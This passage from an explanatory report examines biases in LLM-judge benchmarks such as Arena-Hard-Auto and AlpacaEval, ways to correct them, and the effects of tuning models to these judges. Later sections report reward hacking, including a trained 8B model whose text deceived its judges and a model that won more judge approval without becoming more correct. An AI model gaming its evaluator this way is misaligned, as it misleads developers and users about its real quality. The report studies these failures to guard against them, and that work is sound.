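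These win rates probably overstate the effect of tone because they don't account for which models wrote the answers. If the strongest models of early 2025 were also the most cheerful, cheerful answers would have won often even if tone had no effect. The regression controls for the model, and its coefficient for even the most positive tone is far below its coefficient for length. LMArena also warns that a positive tone may correlate with better answers for reasons the regression doesn't include.

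Emojis themselves seem to have little effect on votes. In LMArena's regression, their coefficient was slightly negative, and it stayed negative when LMArena removed length and markdown from the model. On Compar:IA, more emojis were associated with only 3.3% higher odds of winning. Models that use many emojis are usually cheerful in other ways too, and voters may be responding to those.

Arena-Hard-Auto's judge may score tone differently from arena voters. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the chatty version of each of the three models scored below the plain one, by up to ten points before style control. Chattiness isn't the same as cheerfulness, and jokes are less welcome in answers about code than in casual conversation. Still, a warm and talkative model could do worse on the benchmark than on the arena, and current style control wouldn't correct for this.

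*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) compared seven LLM judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena and found that the judges differed from people most on length, and also clearly on creativity and engagement, bold text, and sentiment. For every judge, the difference on length had the opposite sign to the difference on bold text. If a judge gives too much weight to one of these features and too little to the other, a single label such as "style bias" would cover two opposite errors. The differences were smallest for GPT-4.1, the alternative judge for Arena-Hard-Auto 2.0.

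Voters also favor answers that sound confident. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which describes a toolkit for measuring the personality traits that human feedback rewards, gives each trait a strength, which is positive if arena votes favored the trait and negative if they went against it. Making more confident statements and giving more examples each scored 0.10, about the same as being more factually correct, at 0.11. Acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. These are not separate effects, because the traits overlap: a correct answer can justifiably be confident. But a model could also gain votes by making confident statements without good grounds, and style control that counts tokens and headers won't detect this.

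Apparent completeness is harder to isolate, because a thorough answer and one that only looks thorough have most of their visible features in common. Hu and colleagues wrote a prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers. It raised GPT-4's raw win rate on AlpacaEval from 50.0% to 70.2% and Llama 3 70B's from 34.3% to 56.5%. Some of that gain must come from better answers and some from length, and length control would reduce the second part. The remaining gain could still include credit for briefly covering every aspect of a question, whether or not the user needed it. Arena-Hard-Auto's instructions may encourage this by telling the judge to look for missing information.

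*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that answers unrelated to the prompts have received high scores even with length control, so length control doesn't ensure that a high-scoring answer addresses the question.

### Matching the baseline's length

Hu and colleagues try to correct the judge's errors by changing the comparison instead of running a regression on style. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, keeps baseline answers of different lengths for each instruction and compares the tested model's answer with one in the same length range. A long answer then competes with another long answer, so the judge's preference for length has little effect.

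AdapAlpaca avoids extrapolation because the judge compares answers of similar length. However, it requires baseline answers at every length, and a model may write worse when given a target length. If the long baseline answers contain padding, a padded answer from the tested model is compared with a weaker answer than it should be. AdapAlpaca also adjusts only for length, so the judge's preferences in formatting and tone still affect the score.

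### Calibrating the judge on human labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, ignore the causes of the judge's errors and measure how often it makes them. People label a small set of answer pairs that the judge has also judged. From these labels come two rates. Sensitivity, q₁, is how often the judge picks the tested model when people do, and specificity, q₀, is how often it picks the opponent when people do. If the judge reports a win rate of p, the corrected estimate is

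corrected win rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the judge agrees with people on 90% of the tested model's wins but only 70% of its losses. A model that people prefer half the time then gets a reported win rate of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. The formula corrects this to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 50%.

Calibration estimates how people would vote, including any preference they have for long or cheerful answers. It therefore removes the bias added when the judge amplifies those preferences but keeps the bias inherited from voters, while style control removes both. Calibration better matches the goal of a developer who wants to predict ordinary arena votes.

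Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes for six models from 2023, ranging from LLaMA 13B to GPT-4. They used 10% of the labelled pairs for calibration and repeated the test with 100 random splits. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction brought the average error close to zero for every model. But the 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide for comparing two checkpoints.

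The correction's effect on the ranking depended on the judge. With Gemini 3 Flash, it raised the share of splits that put all six models in the right order from 0% to 37%. With GPT-4.1, it lowered that share from 86% to 46%. GPT-4.1's uncorrected ranking was already good, and the noise from estimating error rates on a small sample outweighed the reduction in bias. When the researchers used 40% of the pairs for calibration, the correction raised GPT-4.1's share from 61% to 75%.

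The main drawback of calibration is that it needs human labels, which a developer could instead count as votes. For the judge in the example and a model that people prefer half the time, the paper's variance formula implies that a corrected interval ten points wide needs about 640 human labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Counting human votes directly gives the same precision with about 384. A judge that is equally accurate in both directions has to match people more than about 85% of the time before calibration can need fewer labels than direct counting. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried on the arena data was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. On AlpacaEval's human labels, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough for estimating GPT-4's win rate.

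Calibration makes more sense if a developer can use the same labels for many checkpoints. But that requires the judge to make errors at the same rates on every checkpoint, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a change in length or style could alter the rates. Suppose a new checkpoint pads its answers, and the judge now agrees with people on only 60% of the comparisons they say it lost. If people still prefer the checkpoint half the time, the judge will give it a 65% win rate, and the old calibration will correct this to 58% instead of 50%. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long answers, which would take more labels.

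### Bias-bounded evaluation

In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) use Arena-Hard-Auto to test a method that needs no human labels. They first measure how much the judge's scores change when something irrelevant changes. For formatting, a language model reformats the answers while keeping nearly the same meaning, and the judge scores them again. The sensitivity, Δ, is the typical size of the change in scores, taken over the whole list of scores.

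The method then pulls every score x towards a central value μ:

new score = αx + (1 − α)μ

With α = 0.5, for instance, every score moves halfway to the center, and so any movement caused by formatting is also halved. Finally, the method adds a little random noise. The aim is a guarantee that a random change of the measured kind will move the list of scores by more than a tolerance τ with a probability of at most δ. The proof requires

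α·Δ·√(2/δ) < τ

Feuer and colleagues report results for τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01. The square root is then about 14, so α·Δ has to stay below 0.035. If the measured sensitivity is 0.1, α can be at most 0.35, and the scores lose about two-thirds of their spread.

With four judges, including GPT-4o-mini and QwQ-32B, the adjusted scores kept a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings, and the correlation stayed above 80% for most combinations of judge and bias. The method therefore preserves much of the judge's original ranking. The researchers didn't compare the adjusted rankings with human votes, so these results don't show that the rankings became more accurate.

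The shrinking also can't correct a ranking, because it reduces the effect of formatting and the real differences between models by the same factor. A model that formatting placed above a better one stays there unless the noise happens to swap them. The proof sets only an upper limit on the noise, so the shrinking is the essential part of the method. The method corrects overconfidence by making gaps look small when formatting alone could have produced them.

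The guarantee covers unknown biases only if they are no larger than the measured ones. The researchers estimate the sensitivity from a limited number of rewritten answers, and if that estimate is too low, the true risk of exceeding the tolerance will be higher than δ.

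## What happens when models are tuned to the benchmark

Developers use Arena-Hard-Auto and its judges in four ways. They report a finished model's score, choose between methods or checkpoints by score, have a similar judge label preference pairs for training, or use a judge's verdict directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. The first use only measures the model, but the other three also shape it, because the score or the judge becomes a tuning target. A high score is then weaker evidence that people would like the model's answers.

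### Reported scores

Arena-Hard still appears in model reports, now usually in version 2. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2*, a page that collects published results, listed 16 models, including eleven from Alibaba's Qwen team and two from Sarvam AI. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had the highest score, 86.2%, and the average was 66.1%. All 16 scores came from the models' developers, and LLM Stats had verified none of them. The page doesn't list the judge or style setting used for each score, so small gaps between companies' scores mean little.

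Research papers usually give more detail. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* names GPT-4.1 as its judge, and so does *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, which reports scores with and without style control.

In 2024, Feuer and colleagues complained that many papers on preference optimization relied mainly or entirely on judge-based benchmarks, yet claimed in their abstracts that their methods improved reasoning, accuracy or safety. A higher Arena-Hard score alone can't support such claims.

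### Keeping the best checkpoint

A developer who never trains on a judge's verdicts can still overfit to the benchmark by testing many checkpoints and keeping the one that scores highest. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each score has an independent random error with a 95% interval of ±2.5 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 2 points too high on average.

The human arena has the same problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that a company gains about 18 arena points by privately testing 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each and publishing only the best result. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points and says it disappears as new votes arrive after release.

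Arena-Hard-Auto gets no new votes, so a checkpoint that happens to suit its prompts keeps that advantage no matter how many times a developer reruns the judge. The developer can remove this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another.

### Why a high correlation can fail under optimization

A benchmark can rank existing models well and still be a poor guide for improving one of them. Suppose a score is the sum of q, the quality that arena voters respond to, and s, an effect of presentation that only the judge responds to. Models from different companies vary a lot in quality. If the standard deviation is 10 points for q and 3 for s, and the two are independent, the correlation between score and quality is

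10 / √(10² + 3²) = 0.96

Now a developer compares variants of a single model. They are nearly equal in quality, with a standard deviation of 1 point, but their presentation varies as much as before. The correlation falls to

1 / √(1² + 3²) = 0.32

If both parts follow a normal distribution, quality accounts on average for 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, of a difference in score. A variant that scores five points above the average variant is probably only about half a point better in quality. The judge hasn't changed, and its correlation with voters across companies is still 0.96.

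These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the two parts separately for Arena-Hard-Auto.

Training can make a benchmark less reliable than selection does, because it can produce answers unlike any of those used to validate the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues note that a model can change its formatting much more easily than improve its content, so training for a higher reward will tend to change the formatting first. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

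### Three models before and after preference training

Feuer and colleagues compared Arena-Hard-Auto with SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks with known answers that test world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They took versions of Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning on three different datasets, then applied DPO to each with about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback.

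| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, before DPO | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu, after DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie, before DPO | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, after DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat, before DPO | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, after DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

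The Arena-Hard score rose with all three datasets, and more than doubled with Magpie, while world knowledge fell by one to two points each time. Safety improved by five points with Magpie and by less than one point with the other two datasets. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. DPO did bring some real benefit, but the Arena-Hard score rose far more than any score on the known-answer tests.

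The table also shows the risk of choosing training data by Arena-Hard score alone. Before DPO, the Magpie model scored four times as high as the Tulu model on Arena-Hard but did worse on all three known-answer measures. The same was true after DPO.

The researchers didn't collect human votes on these models, so people might still have preferred the Magpie model's answers. They found that Arena-Hard-Auto resembled the human arena more than known-answer tests. Across eight leading models, its correlation with the arena was 0.81, well above its correlations with LiveBench and HELM. Those two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.94 with each other.

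GPT-4 had labeled the UltraFeedback pairs, and the benchmark's standard judge was GPT-4-Turbo, so some of the gain may come from teaching the models what one family of judges prefers. An experiment with other labels could test this, but Feuer and colleagues used only one preference dataset. They also tested only 8B models. Because they didn't apply style control, it isn't clear how much of Magpie's gain came from length and formatting. Some of the other preference optimization methods they tried, notably ORPO, did better than DPO, but none improved every measure.

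### How preference training changes the formatting

Zhang and colleagues measured how preference training affects style. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct write five answers to each of 59,000 prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst of each five, and trained Llama on these pairs with DPO. They did this with each of four reward models, and all four resulting chatbots used bold text and lists more often than the original.

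One of the four reward models was trained only on data without bold text or lists. The chatbot tuned with it also used more of both, so removing formatted answers from the reward model's training data wasn't enough to prevent the increase.

The effect was stronger when the chatbot kept generating new answers for the reward model to label during training. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 8B that used little formatting and a reward model they had trained to favor bold text and lists. Repeated rounds of DPO increased the use of both more than a single round did, even though the reward model labeled the same number of answers. One round on 20,000 prompts had already increased it about as much as ordinary DPO on 60,000. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, also increased it more than ordinary DPO. A developer using a biased judge should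 therefore expect more stylistic drift from labeling new answers throughout training than from using a fixed set of pairs.

### The AlpacaEval leaderboard after length control

Many AlpacaEval rankings changed sharply when Dubois and colleagues introduced length control in March 2024. The table shows some of these changes, along with average answer length in characters.

| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | Controlled | Change in rank |
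|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | up 5 |
| Snorkel Mistral, DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | down 8 |
| Contextual Mistral, KTO | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | down 8 |
| Yi 34B with PairRM | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 | down 8 |

The Snorkel model, with only 7 billion parameters, was ahead of Claude 3 Opus before the correction and ten points behind it afterwards. Dubois and colleagues report that the models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained on human preferences. They call this "consistent with the hypothesis" that those models had exploited AlpacaEval's length bias.

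The caution is warranted, because there are other explanations. People in preference datasets tend to choose longer answers, so a developer who had never looked at AlpacaEval could still have trained a long-winded model. The length correction may also have removed credit that some longer answers deserved. Not every model that fell had learned from preferences. Guanaco 13B, which its developers trained by supervised fine-tuning alone, dropped 12 places, though its win rate changed by only half a point.

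Another pair on the leaderboard suggests that optimizing for preferences doesn't have to exploit length. Samba-CoE v0.2 had a raw win rate of 21.8%. A version that generated 16 answers and kept the best one reached 27.0%, and its answers were only about 7% longer. With length control, the two versions scored 27.6% and 31.5%, so the gain shrank from 5.2 points to 3.9. Some of the remaining gain may come from formatting, which AlpacaEval doesn't correct for.

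### Training on arena conversations

A developer can also raise the score by training on conversations from the arena. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7B model from the AI company Cohere. Conversations from arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data, and the rest was Cohere's instruction data. The training was otherwise identical. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

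| Share of arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to arena-like tests and may reflect overfitting.

The experiment shows that the choice of training data can greatly raise an Arena-Hard score without improving academic knowledge. It is weaker evidence of overfitting, because MMLU tests recall through multiple-choice questions, and a model can get much better at answering open requests without knowing more facts. The arena data may simply have contained better examples of long, helpful answers than the data it replaced. A test on open-ended prompts from outside the arena, with human votes, would have been more informative than MMLU.

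Some of the gain may also come from familiar prompts. In the arena traffic that Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. A large training set of arena conversations probably includes questions much like those in Arena-Hard.

LMArena correctly objected that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts and an LLM judge, with no human labels, and so provides no evidence of a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena. In the abstract of its NeurIPS conference version, *The Leaderboard Illusion* says that the gains were on ArenaHard, "a test set from the arena distribution". The result is still evidence about Arena-Hard, but an increase on the benchmark is not necessarily an increase on the arena. The 98.6% agreement between the two was measured on models that other developers had trained in many different ways, and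 it may not hold for a model trained on arena data.

### Using a judge as the reward

Reinforcement learning puts the most pressure on a judge, because the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* reports how 1,000 training steps with the Skywork reward model changed Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash. GPT-4.1 judged the Arena-Hard answers. IFBench measures how well a model follows precise instructions. The token counts include the model's reasoning. The last column for each model shows results for the paper's own length-aware method.

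| | Qwen3-4B: before | After | Length-aware | GLM-4.7-Flash: before | After | Length-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 29.2 | 26.9 | 26.0 | 53.0 | 40.1 | 39.0 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 15.6 | 21.0 | 20.4 | 28.3 | 60.2 | 59.3 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 16.5 | 48.2 | 50.5 | 47.5 | 80.6 | 81.8 |
| Average tokens | 3,792 | 4,207 | 2,845 | 6,571 | 7,199 | 4,904 |

GLM's score on hard prompts more than doubled while its IFBench score fell by 13 points. Without the IFBench result, the training would look like a complete success. The gains may still be real, since a model can become a better writer while getting worse at following exact constraints, but a developer who needs both would want to know about the drop.

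Problems with known answers can show when a model has only learned to get the judge's approval. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) used Gemma 3 12B both as the model in training and as the judge of its own solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judge didn't see the correct answers. In three of five training runs, the share of solutions that the judge accepted rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, but the share that was correct didn't change significantly. In those runs the judge accepted 75% to 82% of wrong solutions, up from 54% before training. The solutions also became longer, and the share that reached the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. None of this happened in the other two runs, so the outcome can depend on chance during training.

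The clearest failure on Arena-Hard itself comes from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by researchers at Meta and Yale. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with a small judge model that compared pairs of answers and reasoned before each verdict. GPT-4.1 then judged the trained model's answers on Arena-Hard 2.0 with style control. The 8B model scored 86.2 on hard prompts and 90.8 on creative writing, almost level with OpenAI's o3, which scored 86.8 and 92.4. Without style control, the 8B model beat the baselines more than 95% of the time.

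The model had learned to write text that misled the judge about the task and the quality of its answer, but it hadn't become nearly as capable as o3. Style control couldn't correct for the misleading text because it covers only length and markdown.

The same study provides a real case of a high correlation failing under optimization. The researchers trained small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and measured how well they agreed with it on ordinary answers, using a scale where 100 is perfect. A judge that reasoned reached 89.3, and one that used written scoring guidelines without reasoning reached 89.7. A chatbot trained with the non-reasoning judge got high scores from that judge but not from gpt-oss-120b. A chatbot trained with the reasoning judge got undeserved high scores from both that judge and gpt-oss-120b.

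Training with rewards from a judge can also improve more than a model's style. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages that was trained using a judge's rankings of 16 answers to each prompt. After this training, the model gained 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 5.8 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. These are selected gains, and the developers mention that the model got worse at some other things, but the gains are too large and varied to come from style alone.

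The developers also stopped early, using the checkpoint from step 20 to limit how far the model drifted from its starting point, even though the judge scored another checkpoint higher. In the Meta and Yale experiment with single-answer judges, the model began to improve rapidly only after about 700 to 1,000 steps, probably when it learned to deceive the judge. The step counts aren't directly comparable because the training setups differ, but stopping early gives a model less time to learn such tricks.

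### Is style part of what users want?

A developer accused of tuning for style can answer that users like the style. On this argument, chatbots are meant to be useful, layout and detail make answers easier to use, and a benchmark that imitates human votes should reward whatever wins those votes.

Human votes on tuned models give this defence some support. Huang and colleagues compared chatbots trained by AI agents with NVIDIA's own instruction-tuned model. In the second round, NVIDIA's model led the chatbot trained by OpenAI's Astra by 93 rating points, but the two were level with style control. In a short extra round, people chose NVIDIA's model in 39 of 65 direct comparisons and Astra's in 18. A developer who looked only at the style-controlled ratings would have missed this clear preference.

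Because the judge is meant to imitate arena votes, it is defensible for it to reward length and style as much as voters do, but not more. Tuning a model to exploit the excess raises only its benchmark score, so a developer has to ask people to compare the model's answers from before and after tuning to find out whether they prefer the tuned version.

Votes also can't reveal every flaw in a model. The Magpie model's loss of 1.8 points in world knowledge is too small for anyone to notice in one conversation, and a person who asks a question often can't tell whether a confident answer is wrong. Users may prefer the new model and still get more false information from it. The defence doesn't apply to the Meta and Yale model, whose text influenced the judge without helping the user.

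### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard against padding is to account for length during training. The obvious way is to subtract a penalty from the reward of long answers or add a bonus for short ones, but this can have side effects. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each answer with others to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage (a reward above the group's average) more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose four answers have rewards of 0.72, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.64, so the average is 0.68. If the third answer gets a bonus of 0.12 for being short, it moves from below average to the top of the group, and the average rises to 0.71. The second answer is now below average, so training will discourage it although it hasn't changed. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*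 found that one existing method reversed the sign of 11.7% of advantages in this way when the rewards were finely graded.

The paper's own method calculates the advantages from quality alone and only then adds a bonus:

new advantage = advantage + λh

h ranges from 0 to 1 and is above zero only for answers that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average of such answers. Poor answers therefore get no bonus for being short, and good answers aren't penalized for being long. The strength of the bonus, λ, is larger when the good answers are close in quality, so length matters most in those cases.

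The method made answers about 32% shorter than ordinary training did and kept 98% to 102% of the average gain across the three benchmarks. Two older methods, one from NVIDIA's report on its Nemotron 3 Nano model, kept only 68% to 76% of the gain at similar lengths. This suggests that much of the extra text didn't raise the scores. But the loss on IFBench grew slightly, as the table above shows, so controlling length doesn't fix the other effects of training on a proxy.

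The size and shape of a length penalty matter too. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports that when the first version of its penalty rewarded the shortest reasoning, the model stopped reasoning altogether. A second version, which pulled the length towards a target from both sides, shortened the reasoning by 60% but lowered the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. The final penalty acts in only one direction, so it doesn't draw the model towards an artificial length.

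To reduce formatting bias, Zhang and colleagues gave the reward model two outputs. They trained one to capture the effect of formatting and the other to be uncorrelated with it, so that developers can use the second alone. The ordinary reward model preferred bold text in 89.0% of otherwise identical pairs and lists in 92.5%. The corrected one preferred them in 50.5% and 53.0%, and its accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, stayed about the same. Deleting every training pair that contained bold text or lists also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. These results are for the reward model, and a chatbot trained with it might still learn to exploit other features.

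Scores from a held-out judge, one that has no role in training, can reveal that a model has learned the quirks of a particular judge. In the Meta and Yale study, chatbots trained with judges that didn't reason eventually earned the maximum reward of 9 from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. A developer who tracked both scores would have seen the problem. Penalizing the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point didn't prevent the problem.

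However, a held-out judge doesn't help when the judges share a weakness. GPT-4.1 wasn't used in training, and it judged with different prompts and a different form of comparison, but the 8B model still deceived it. The researchers also added warnings about the trick to gpt-oss-120b's instructions, but this didn't work. They discovered the deception by reading the answers. In the experiment with single-answer judges, they read more than 100 outputs and found the same pattern in all of them, so a quick look at a few dozen would have been enough.

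Tests with known answers are harder to game because a persuasive wrong answer still counts as wrong. They revealed the lost knowledge in Feuer and colleagues' models and the inflated approval in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. That paper also built the idea into training. It attributes the failure to what the judge sees when it decides, and a reward that changed this prevented the inflation in all three runs that used it. In those runs, the judge accepted only about 0.5% of wrong solutions.

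Developers have to choose tests that measure what they want to protect. MMLU scores barely changed in Singh and colleagues' experiment, but they would not have shown whether answers to open requests had become better or just more like arena answers. Creative writing, where scores rose most in the Qwen and GLM experiments, has no answer key, so developers have to rely on human comparisons. These should preferably compare the model before and after tuning, on prompts that were not used in training or in choosing the checkpoint.
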